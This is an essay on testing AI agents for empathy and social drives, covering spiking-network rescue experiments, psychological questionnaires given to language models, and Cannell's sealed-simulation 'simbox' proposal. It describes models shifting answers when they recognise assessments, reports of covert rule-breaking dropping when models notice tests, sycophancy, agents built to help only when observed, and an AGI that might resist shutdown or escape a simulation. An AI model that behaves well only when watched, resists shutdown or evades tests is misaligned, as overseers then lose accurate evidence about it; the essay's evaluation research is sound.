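Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built agents that follow the brain more closely. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) used a spiking neural network, in which artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses. Agent A first explored a grid containing a dangerous object. Hitting the object damaged the agent's controls, so that a command to go right might send it left. This error triggered an artificial pain signal and turned the agent red. After 100 rounds of training, the sight of red activated A's own pain neurons.

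The experimenters then put A in a safe zone and a second agent, B, in danger. When B was hurt and turned red, A's pain neurons fired, and A learned to reach a switch that let B escape. The design can therefore produce a rescue, but the paper reports no comparison with an agent that lacked the pain link, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour depends on the drive.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, added that comparison and made helping lower A's score. A earned 10 points for reaching its own goal and lost one for each step, including those of a detour to free B. The researchers also weakened A's response to distress by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons. Once training had settled, A rescued B in every episode when those neurons fired at 95% of the full rate, in five to nine of every ten episodes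 at 70%, in three to six at 45%, and in none at 10%.

The reward function gave extra weight to relieving B's distress, so the perfect score at 95% mostly confirms that the weighting worked. The agents with less empathy are more informative. Those in the middle range usually helped when the switch was close, but much less often when it was far. Even some agents with very low empathy helped occasionally if the detour was short. A test with the switch next to the agent would therefore give some of them a false pass. A better test would gradually increase the distance and record where each agent stops helping.

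In another experiment, B sometimes pretended to be in distress. Over ten trials, A made 63 unnecessary rescues and reached its own goal only four times. The researchers then had A also consider B's surroundings, which ended the unnecessary rescues, though they admit that B's deception was crude.

An agent built to check whether distress is real might ignore a staged accident. To score its sympathy fairly, a tester would need to make the accident convincing or show that the agent believed it was real.

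### Did removing the drive remove anything else?

Zhao and colleagues also put three agents in a world with ten snowdrifts. Whenever one agent clears a drift, every agent gets a reward of 6, and the agent that cleared it loses 4. Groups with high empathy cleared about 8.5 drifts on average, while groups with no empathy cleared about 0.3.

That result is weaker evidence for the drive than it looks, because an ordinary reinforcement learning program with no social drive cleared 4.3 drifts. It had a selfish reason to, since an agent that clears a drift still gains 6 − 4 = 2 points. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain why the zero-empathy agents did so much worse. Perhaps their learning method suited the task less well, or depended on the empathy signal that the experimenters had removed. A fair experiment on drive removal would first rule out a general learning fault like this.

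The choice of partner also affected the results. An agent with 75% empathy often left the work to a partner with 100%, but cleared drifts reliably when its partner had little or no empathy. If a tester paired the agent only with a very helpful partner, it could look lazy or uncaring.

### Understanding without caring

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) argues that current work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising feelings and performing sympathy, and that its neglect of affect encourages sociopathic behaviour. The paper proposes making AI artificially vulnerable and adding affective empathy.

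Yoshida and Man's results support part of this, since knowing that a partner was hungry did not lead an agent to feed it. But their games gave an uncoupled agent little or no reason to help, so the result follows partly from the design. The two lines of work also share an author, Kingson Man, so they are not independent. The uncoupled agents were indifferent, not hostile. Harm for its own sake would require something else, such as the envy term in the apple games, though an indifferent agent could still hurt somebody whenever it benefited from doing so.

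It is also not clear that an agent has to be vulnerable. Hughes's guilty agents had no body to protect, and they still gave away apples even though this left them worse off.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, is working on vulnerability at the University of Southern California. In USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026), he says an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". He proposes giving an AI internal variables that represent its health, which bad actions would disturb and good actions would stabilise. Developers would still have to decide which actions counted as bad, as with any reward function. An AI with a strong interest in its own health might also resist being switched off.

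The same article describes work by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student there, who prompts chatbots to adopt antisocial personalities. Her chatbots get their personalities from a prompt, so they have no known social drive to check a test result against, unlike the agents in these games.

Perspective-taking has a larger role in newer simulations. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) approaches altruism through imagination and theory of mind, and *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) adds empathy to agents that act to bring about the observations they prefer. Better perspective-taking should help an agent notice when help is needed, but it would also help the agent work out what a tester wants to see.

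The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests machines' social understanding with tasks based on research with babies. According to *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), a program watches eight demonstrations of how a figure behaves and then judges whether a further scene is plausible. For example, it should expect a figure to take an efficient route, to go for an object it has chosen before, and to prefer a goal it can reach. All five sets of tasks concern what somebody is trying to do, and none tests whether the program would help, so a completely indifferent program could get full marks.

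The benchmark could still be useful as a control. If an agent fails to help and also fails to understand simple goals, the tester has less reason to attribute the failure to help to its social drive.

### A blind test of the tests

A study based on these experiments could measure how often a battery of social tests gives the wrong answer. One team would train many agents in a world like Yoshida and Man's, giving each agent one of four drives. A second team would test the agents without knowing which drive each had. The weights below are illustrative, and the expected results are inferences from the experiments above.

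| Drive | Weight on the partner's state | Expected behaviour | How a tester could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | Feeds a hungry partner, even at some cost | Fails it because it has not learned to read the partner |
| Weakened | 0.05 | Helps mainly when helping is cheap | Passes it because the food is close by |
| Removed | 0 | Looks after itself | Passes it because helping also pays |
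| Sign-flipped | −0.5 | Gains from its partner's hunger | Mistakes it for an indifferent agent |

Confusing a missing drive with a reversed one would be almost unavoidable in the original food-sharing game, because either kind of agent would keep eating and let its partner starve. To tell them apart, the battery would need a task in which an agent could make its partner worse off, as the button in Take apples allows.

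The study could run as follows.

1. The first team trains several hundred agents with each drive, using different random starting values, and checks that each can look after itself.
2. It removes all labels and shuffles the agents.
3. The second team fixes its pass marks in advance, runs the tests, and records a pass or a fail for each agent and a guess about its fault.
4. Both teams compare the results with the labels and publish the false passes for each fault, along with the number of intact agents that failed.

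A single overall accuracy figure would not be enough, because a test battery could detect every hostile agent and still pass most of the weakly sympathetic ones.

The number of agents matters because false passes may be rare. If none of 20 faulty agents passed, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 faulty agents with no false passes. Testing that many should be feasible, since Zhao and colleagues' model has only about 16,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

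None of the experiments above was such a study. Hughes's team, Yoshida and Man, and Zhao and colleagues all evaluated agents they had built themselves. Zhao and colleagues came closest because they compared several strengths of the same drive, but they did not reverse the drive or use independent testers who did not know each agent's empathy level.

### Too simple to mask

Even a very good result would not address the problem of masking. On the row of squares, Yoshida and Man's uncoupled possessor without social information receives eight numbers: five for its position, two for whether it is carrying food and one for its energy. None of them encodes whether anyone is watching or what a tester hopes to see. The agent cannot distinguish a test from any other episode, so it cannot learn to behave well only during tests.

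The false-pass rate measured in these agents would therefore probably underestimate the rate for an AGI that recognised tests. Simple agents are more useful for ruling tests out. If an agent with no social drive and no way of hiding its absence often passes a helping task, there is little reason to trust that task with a more capable agent, whether in a laboratory or in a sealed simulation such as Jacob Cannell's proposed simbox.

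To build in a crude form of masking, experimenters could add a ninth number that indicates when an observer is present, and reward an agent without the coupling for feeding its partner only when that number signals an observer. The agent should then learn to help only when observed, much like an agent that seeks approval but lacks sympathy. Including some of these agents in the blind study would show whether the testers check how agents behave after the observer leaves. These agents would be fairly easy to catch, however, because the experimenters would control the signal that an observer is present. An AGI might find its own signs of a test, including some that its developers had not noticed.

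## Psychological tests given to language models

Language models have the opposite weakness. They can recognise a test, but nobody knows what social drives they have, if any.

A language model first learns to predict human text, and developers then train it on examples and ratings of good answers. The text includes psychologists' questionnaires, their scoring keys and much discussion about which answers make a good impression. A brain-like AGI would learn mainly from reward during its own experience, so an innate drive could start to shape it before it read anything about empathy. Results from language models are therefore only partial evidence. They can show how a test fails when the subject knows human culture well, but not how a working or broken drive would affect the answers.

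### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Early studies often used the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with 27 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. It measures Machiavellianism (a manipulative outlook), narcissism and psychopathy. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) gave it to five models in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*. The order of the options can affect a model's answer, so they took three answers for each of the 120 possible orders and averaged the results. The table shows the four OpenAI models, oldest first.

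| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Average person | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the models had dark patterns that safety training had not removed. But the psychopathy scores fell with each newer model, and GPT-4's was below the human average. Many psychopathy statements are openly nasty, so training against offensive text may just teach a model to reject them.

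GPT-4's average across the three traits was slightly above the human average in Li's data but below it in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which also found that most other models' answers varied too much to count as stable traits. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) found that most models scored at or below the human norm for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. On one day, however, GPT adopted a negative persona and scored just above the human average for both. A score may therefore reflect the persona a model has adopted during the test.

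Li and colleagues also lowered the dark-trait scores of one model, Llama 2, by training it on answers to a different personality questionnaire, a method that would not count as treatment for a callous person.

### Answers that shift under assessment

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. When the number of questions in each new conversation rose from one to 20, GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 out of 5, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 88% of the population.

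GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time, and its answers shifted less than GPT-4's.

When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 explicitly that it was completing a personality survey, its answers shifted even if they asked only one question, so the shift didn't require earlier answers for later ones to follow. Part of the shift could still come from a tendency to agree with statements, because rewording every item in the negative reduced it to 0.54 standard deviations.

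*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) studied dark traits in seven more recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3. The researchers used TRAIT, a test with about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait. For each situation, a model chooses one of four responses, two of which fit the trait. Its score is the percentage of its choices that fit. For a baseline, the researchers told the models that their answers were private. They then described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre and gave the same items again, without asking the models to make a good impression.

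All seven models' psychopathy scores fell in the job condition, and most models' scores for the other two traits fell too. A description of a court assessment had weaker effects and slightly raised two models' psychopathy scores.

Popa and colleagues also measured how consistently the answers changed in one direction. Their index simplifies to

*Q* = (*n*₊ − *n*₋) / (*n*₊ + *n*₋ + 1)

where *n*₊ is the number of answers that became darker and *n*₋ the number that became kinder. If 10 answers out of 1,000 become darker and 60 kinder, *Q* is −0.70 and the score falls by five percentage points. If a model gave only three dark answers to begin with and changes all three, *Q* is −0.75, but the score falls by just 0.3 points. Most models' psychopathy scores started near zero, so even a large *Q* for that trait may reflect only a few answers.

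The models may not have been concealing anything. A description of a treatment centre might make caring answers more likely because they suit the setting. In most models, describing a leadership job that would harm employees raised the scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism, which fits either explanation. Researchers also have no honest baseline for a language model. They can ask people to answer a questionnaire truthfully before asking them to fake it, but telling a model "your answers are private" is just another prompt.

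### Self-description and conduct

These doubts would matter less if a model's description of itself predicted its behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 12 models trained to follow instructions. The models completed questionnaires on personality and self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking, and another measured sycophancy, here the tendency to change an answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees.

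Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness (β = 3.95) but had almost no effect on sycophancy (β = 0.03). In one large model, Qwen3 235B, 82% of the links ran in the predicted direction. None of the tasks involved helping or comforting anyone.

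Broad traits don't predict specific actions well in people either, with correlations rarely above .20. Members of the same team therefore tried narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a particular task, such as flipping cards carefully, and gave them the task in the same conversation or a separate one. The table shows the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour.

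| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

When models described themselves and did the tasks in the same conversation, the average link between self-description and behavior on the first three tasks was about as strong as in people. When the two were in separate conversations, the link for sycophancy disappeared, and only two of the 11 models kept a reliably positive link overall. The models described themselves fairly consistently, but their sycophancy in one conversation did not predict their sycophancy in another. Within a single conversation, their earlier answers seem to have worked as instructions. On implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes was associated with more stereotyped answers.

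Questions written for humans may also be the wrong ones to ask language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests, and had each model answer every item 30 times. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies. The final scales were very internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha of at least .93), but the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was .09.

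The mismatch between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their replies is clearest for caution. The raters agreed fairly well on which models were cautious, but the correlation with the models' own descriptions was −.14. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at .40. Each of these figures is imprecise because only 25 models were tested, but the upper confidence limit for the average correlation was only .18.

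On one scale of how well a model adapts to and engages with its user, models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models and at .18 with ratings by people. The difference was significant on only one uncorrected test. If it is real, a company that used one model to check another's self-description could be falsely reassured.

### The case against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that human psychological tests are invalid for AI unless researchers validate them again. They compare giving AI these tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor might return a number even though the arm has no pulse.

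Their argument rests on a standard model of how a test works. A person's answer to item *i* is

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden trait, such as callousness, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects it, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. Psychologists estimate αᵢ and λᵢ from large samples of people. A test is *measurement invariant* if members of two groups who have the same level of the trait give the same spread of answers. If λᵢ is near zero in language models, their answers have little to do with the trait, however human the scores look.

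A model can also easily get human-looking scores by accident. Questionnaires often reverse half of their items, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. On a 1-to-5 scale, a program that answers 5 to everything scores 5 on half the items and 1 on the rest. Its average is 3, which is close to a typical person's score on many traits. Sühr and colleagues report that some instruction-trained models answer this way.

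Adapted tests can be reliable without predicting conduct. Defenders of these tests can point to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), which cites research where large instruction-trained models gave reliable measurements. But Contreras's scales were also reliable, and they predicted almost nothing about conduct.

Other researchers accept much of the criticism and change the format. Popa and colleagues consider it inappropriate to give human questionnaires directly to language models, and chose TRAIT because its questions are about what a model would do in a concrete situation. This should make it harder for the model to give an idealized description of itself. However, Contreras wrote both direct statements and scenarios about the same tendencies, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated. At least one format must have failed to measure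 those tendencies, and only comparing the answers with the models' behavior could show which.

A more modest defence of these questionnaires is that they could be useful without measuring a trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses seven human scales, including one for sadistic impulses, to draw out responses. It does not use them to diagnose anything or combine them into one score. A questionnaire used this way could still show that something changed between two versions of a model.

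A similar debate began earlier over intelligence tests. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers can game tests designed for humans because they have access to the tasks, and recommends using psychometric methods to build new tests for AI. For social drives, that would mean writing new test items and checking them on agents whose drives the experimenters know.

### Lies and generosity in games

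Games at least require the model to make a choice. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, used a game in which a sender knows which option pays more and advises a receiver who does not. In three rounds, lying earned the sender more at the receiver's expense, and ordinary models lied 34.3% of the time. In three others, honesty helped the receiver and cost the sender little or nothing, and ordinary models told the truth 80.3% of the time.

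The researchers then trained copies of seven models on extreme answers to dark-trait questionnaires. Copies trained to answer like narcissists lied in about 54% of rounds of the first kind and told the truth in about 60% of rounds of the second. Copies trained on only 36 items about Machiavellianism changed their answers to moral dilemmas. In dilemmas where even a person who cares only about total benefit should reject the harmful act, they endorsed it 54% of the time, compared with 22.3% for ordinary models.

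Han's team had found that telling a model to adopt a trait barely affected its behavior. The result here may be stronger because training changes the model itself, but the games and dilemmas were also short written choices, much like another questionnaire. Copies trained on the kind answers scored 1.89 on the Short Dark Triad, compared with 2.73 for ordinary models, so a developer could also use this method to produce a reassuring profile with a few dozen examples.

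In a larger study from 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT's choices in several economic games with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. Where the chatbots differed from the average person, they tended to be more generous and cooperative, and acted roughly as if they were maximising the average of their own payoff and their partner's. A player who did this in the Swiss children's games would choose (1,1) over (1,0) and (1,2) over (1,1), and would have no preference between (1,1) and (2,0). These are the generous choices expected of an agent whose main social drive is Sympathy Reward.

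A language model can produce this pattern without any such drive. Its training data includes descriptions of these games and of how considerate people play them, and the points have no value to it outside the prompt. The simulated agents that took a detour to free a partner at least gave up some of the reward they had learned to pursue.

### Why a compassionate reply does not show a drive

People often rate a chatbot's replies as more caring than a human's. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on a public forum. Health professionals who did not know who had written each reply rated 45.1% of the chatbot's as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. But the chatbot's replies were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers who may have been in a hurry.

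The raters judged only the text. Their ratings show that the reply contained what a worried patient would like to hear, which requires some knowledge of patients, but they don't show what led the model to write it. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people like warmth, so a kind manner earns reward whether or not the patient's distress has any effect inside the model. Doctors can also write kind letters out of habit, but they have at least been patients.

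Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people considered an AI-written reply more empathic if they believed a person had written it. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This behavior looks more like approval-seeking than sympathy.

Questionnaires have a similar problem. On a 5-point empathy scale, the ordinary models in Lulla's study scored 4.53 for sharing others' feelings and 4.64 for not enjoying others' pain, but only 3.62 for understanding feelings. Their answers therefore described more caring than understanding. Byrnes expects the reverse in an agent without social drives.

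### Recognising a test

More capable models also notice tests that don't look like questionnaires. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, checked models' written reasoning for signs of this. During one experimental training run, the rate at which the reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

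The same project trained models not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a set of tests. The researchers also found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test, and so could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more failures this could hide. If a model fails 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and none of those it does, recognising 20.6% of tests lowers its measured failure rate to 7.9%, which is not very misleading. Recognising 90% lowers the measured rate to 1%. Estimates of recognition based on written reasoning are probably too low, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

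Developers now discuss models' recognition of tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with those suspicions, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the model recognised Apollo's early tests as tests so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

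Many test scenes look artificial, and an accurate model of the world should reflect that, so recognizing a test is not deceptive by itself. It becomes a problem when the language model behaves differently because of it.

### What carries over to a brain-like AGI

Contaminated items would affect any AGI that read widely. Developers could keep psychology texts away from it or write new items, but new wording alone would not be enough. Salecha and colleagues found a similar bias when they paraphrased the questions, and the effects of training Lulla's models carried over to a questionnaire that shared no items with the training.

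A brain-like AGI should be able to recognize tests too, because doing so depends on understanding what people are doing and why, and it would need that understanding for almost any work with people. The percentages from language models can't be used to predict how often it would recognize a test.

An AGI would also learn manners from training, as language models do, if developers rewarded it for replies that people like. Ordinary language-model training includes nothing like Sympathy Reward, though reward from people's ratings has something in common with Approval Reward. In Byrnes's terms, a language model's high empathy score would therefore be a false pass if anyone took it as evidence of an innate drive. A model might still have learned something that works like sympathy from the people it imitates, and none of these tests could detect the difference.

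The particular scores that language models get on these tests do not carry over to brain-like AGI, and neither does the ease with which a few dozen examples change a model's character. In a brain-like AGI, a built-in drive would keep producing reward and penalty as the agent learned, which might or might not reverse such a change. Studying language models cannot settle this question because they have no known drive of this kind.

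The gap seen between separate conversations may not carry over to a brain-like AGI either. An AGI with a continuous memory would remember what it had said about itself, so its answers to a questionnaire could influence its conduct long afterwards, as they did within a single conversation in Kocielnik's study. This is another reason to observe an agent before questioning it.

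## Arguments over testing a brain-like AGI during training

An agent that remembers being questioned and knows that its developers keep logs may never behave as if no one were watching. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposes avoiding this by raising agents that have never heard of computers, simulations or tests. Critics mostly agree that testing agents this way would be useful, but several doubt that a pass would show how an AGI would behave in the real world.

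### Growing up in a simbox

A simbox (simulation sandbox) is a sealed virtual world where agents are born, grow up and usually die. Very little information from our world gets in. The simplest version would be a text adventure game run by a language model, in which several agents type commands and talk to one another. Later versions might look like Minecraft, and the most advanced would be realistic fantasy worlds in which magic replaces technology. Magic lets the designers include something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon without teaching the agents any computer science.

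The developers would be testing a design more than any individual agent. If agents of one design turned out well in many simulated worlds, they would train a new agent of that design in the real world. Cannell hopes that this approach would add only about one full training run to the cost of a project, since most of the money goes on exploratory runs anyway.

Cannell's agents would start out selfish. A newborn agent has to learn how the world works before it can help anybody, and Cannell thinks the best motive for that learning is empowerment, roughly a drive to gain control over one's own future. As the agent learned to predict what others want, a circuit would connect those predictions to its own motives, and concern for others would gradually take over. Byrnes finds the plan very similar to his own.

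Cannell's agents, however, would mainly try to give others more control over their future, whereas Sympathy Reward responds to how others feel. An agent that worked as Cannell intends might mend a crying neighbour's plough but not comfort her, so it would fail a comforting task even though it had no fault.

### Judges the agents never meet

The tests would work roughly as follows.

1. The designers of the world steer agents into situations where their choices matter a great deal to others.
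2. Random panels of human judges watch and score how well each agent serves the others' interests.
3. The developers combine the scores and train simple AI programs to predict them, so that they can test far more behaviour than people have time to watch.
4. The judges also inspect the agents' minds, including records of past thoughts and any inner monologue they can read.

In ordinary training on human ratings, an agent that fools a rater earns reward, and so learns to fool raters. Agents in a simbox don't know that the judges exist, and the ratings play no part in their learning. They could still learn to impress their neighbours, so this arrangement would not prevent approval-seeking without sympathy.

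The tests would begin with simple situations that call for empathy and end with one in which an agent has gained enormous power. In Cannell's example, the winner of a long struggle acquires magic and must either die to bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, or rule forever while they stay dead. Cannell sees this as a stand-in for a choice that a future AGI may face about humanity. Afterwards, the developers could copy the losers out of several such worlds and ask which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

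In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that a ruthless agent that avoids misbehaving only because it might get caught will wait until it has a really good plan. Helping someone pick up a marker won't reveal much about such an agent, because the task takes little effort and the agent would gain almost nothing by refusing. The final choice partly answers this worry, since an agent that has already won has little reason to keep waiting.

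The agent might still make the kind choice for the wrong reason. If it had strong Approval Reward, it could choose to die because everyone it revived would remember it as their saviour. The losers could also vote for the most charming winner rather than the kindest. A better test of sympathy would let the agent save the others only if somebody else got the credit. Even then, the developers would observe only one such choice in each simulated history.

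### Scores that rise and fall

Cannell expects an agent's scores to fluctuate, especially early in development, while its selfish motives for learning compete with its growing concern for others. He notes that very altruistic adults may have been selfish children, and that nobody judges them for it. He therefore wants many evaluations of agents of different ages and sizes, so that researchers can learn to predict how a design will turn out.

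This fits the research on callous boys, half of whom improved by adolescence. But it also lets developers dismiss any bad result as a stage the agent will grow out of. They could guard against this by writing down in advance when they expect the scores to improve and what result would make them abandon the design.

### Gods and other imagined judges

Cannell is not very worried that agents would discover the simulation, because an agent that grew up in a world without advanced technology would lack the necessary concepts, however good its design. He suggests that even Einstein, raised in a village around 400 BCE, would most likely have become a farmer.

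Cannell worries more about religion. An agent that expects a god to reward or punish it after death has a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges could not tell how it would behave without that belief. Belief in divine judgement has appeared in many human societies, so agents might well invent it. He would give them beliefs closer to Confucianism or Greek philosophy, or a belief in gods who judge people by rules unrelated to kindness.

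Even without divine judgement, an agent could still imagine an audience. Byrnes notes that people can care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character. An agent with Approval Reward might similarly behave well because it imagined a dead teacher's approval.

The judges could look inside an agent's mind to find out why it behaved well, but Cannell concedes that doing this for every important decision may take too many resources. Reading the agent's inner monologue would take fewer. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes supports trying this but doubts that it would reveal everything. His own inner monologue is full of made-up terms that mean nothing to anyone else, and the same words can go with very different thoughts.

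### Realism and leaks

*Blog post review* (2022) is fairly favourable to simboxes but questions much of Cannell's wider plan. Its main concern is computing power. A small village would probably be enough to reveal many types of psychopathy, but testing how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger society. A small simulated world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the simulated world seemed to offer whole planets' resources, the agent might try to use them, fail, and become suspicious.

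Cannell replies that most of the computing power would go to the agents' minds, and that video games already produce huge landscapes and crowds of minor characters with little computation. But such simple characters make sympathy harder to test. If a villager only acts out pain without feeling it, an agent that works this out and walks past may be right not to care, and the judges could mistake its good judgement for callousness.

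The full agents might not differ much from one another either. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. A hundred near-copies passing a test would be much weaker evidence than a hundred separately raised agents passing it.

Keeping the agents ignorant also means keeping them off the internet, where they could read about simulations, machine learning and safety tests. Somebody would have to write or generate an entire culture for them to learn from instead. In the cheapest simbox, the language model running the game has probably read a great deal of internet text and could accidentally introduce a modern idea into a medieval village.

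### From the simbox to the world

Byrnes calls simbox testing "an excellent idea" and wants researchers to start building the software and the habits for it now. But he would treat it as a layer of protection on top of other reasons to expect an AGI to be safe. He is much less optimistic than Cannell that developers can both contain an agent and use the results to make later agents safe.

Byrnes is mainly concerned that keeping the agents ignorant of computers, which protects the test, also makes the simbox unlike the real world. The same training procedure might produce kind agents in a world without computers and dangerous ones in ours. An agent that learns what computation is may revise its ideas of what a person is, what it is itself, and who can suffer. Byrnes considers this change dangerous and hard to reason about. Testing for it in a simbox is also risky, since an agent that understands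 computers is more likely to work out where it is and try to escape.

The gap would be especially wide for the AGI that Byrnes currently favours, which would have access to every book and website and would discuss with people how to protect the world from dangerous AI. A simbox agent would have none of this experience, and would learn to seek approval from other agents instead of people.

Cannell answers that people born in 2000 AD are about as altruistic as people born 2,000 years earlier, despite everything humanity has learned since. A good AGI design should be at least as robust. The comparison gives some reason to hope that an AGI's altruism would survive learning new concepts, but people in both periods had similar bodies and lived among others of roughly equal ability. An AGI might be able to copy itself and outthink everyone around it. Many people 2,000 years ago accepted slavery,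 which would count as a serious failure in an AGI.

A large difference in power might matter more than new ideas. Byrnes says that when he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable agent might be unable to imagine getting caught, and could then lose any restraint that depended on imagining it. After going back and forth, Byrnes concludes that pride in being honest can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of setup. A test among equals could not show whether a given agent has that kind of pride. Cannell's final choice comes closer to testing for it, because the agent then has power over everybody else.

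How much developers can learn from a simbox also depends on what they know beforehand. In one approach that Byrnes describes, they have a theory of why their design should produce kind agents, and they use the simbox to check it. For example, if the theory implies that the design recognises people by their faces, they can stage accidents in which the victim wears a mask. In the other, they have no such theory and keep adjusting the design until the agents behave well. Byrnes considers the second approach problematic because the developers would not know which differences between the simbox and the world could stop the agents from behaving well.

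Cannell thinks developers may prefer the first approach but will mostly have to settle for the second, since trial and error drove most of the progress in deep learning. Byrnes replies that Cannell's own plan contains more theory than this suggests. Trial and error has worked well for image recognition partly because developers could see a released program's mistakes and correct them, and they might not get that chance with a powerful AGI.

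Engineers meet a milder form of this problem whenever they use simulators. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), a blog post about reinforcement learning, says that work in a simulator can't guarantee success on a real system but can rule out options that had no chance of working. A simbox would also be useful for ruling out options, even if passing its tests were a poor predictor of behavior outside it.

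### Raising the agent among people

Letting the agent grow up with real people is one way to narrow the gap. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly propose raising an AGI in a loving human family. They would do this only after working out how human social instincts function and installing them in the AGI, so they don't expect the family to create the instincts. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, but he is not sure that it is necessary, practical or the best option.

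A family would see the agent in thousands of situations that no tester had planned, as parents and teachers see the children they rate. But parents also react to what they see, so the agent would get constant practice at pleasing them, and they might become too fond of it to judge it fairly. A childhood at human speed could also take too long, because in the scenario Byrnes plans for, other groups build their own brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, and possibly within months.

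Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj's *AGI Preschool* (2009) proposed a more structured upbringing, in a virtual nursery school where an early, roughly humanlike AGI would learn and be assessed through a wide range of children's activities. They mainly wanted to measure progress towards general intelligence and were not looking for missing social drives. Tests for those drives, such as a dropped marker or a trapped finger, would be easy to add.

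The drawback is that the same activities would serve as both lessons and tests. If a teacher praises an agent for handing back a marker on Monday, its helpfulness on Tuesday is weaker evidence about its drives. Developers could avoid this by testing a saved copy of the agent and letting the original continue without memory of the test.

### What a pass is worth

To see how masking would affect the results, suppose developers have 200 agents, half with a working social drive and half with a defective one. Working agents pass a test 90% of the time, and defective agents pass 20%.

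Without masking, 90 working agents and 20 defective ones pass. An agent that passes therefore has a 90/110, or 82%, chance of having a working drive. Of the 90 agents that fail, 80 are defective, so an agent that fails has an 89% chance of being defective.

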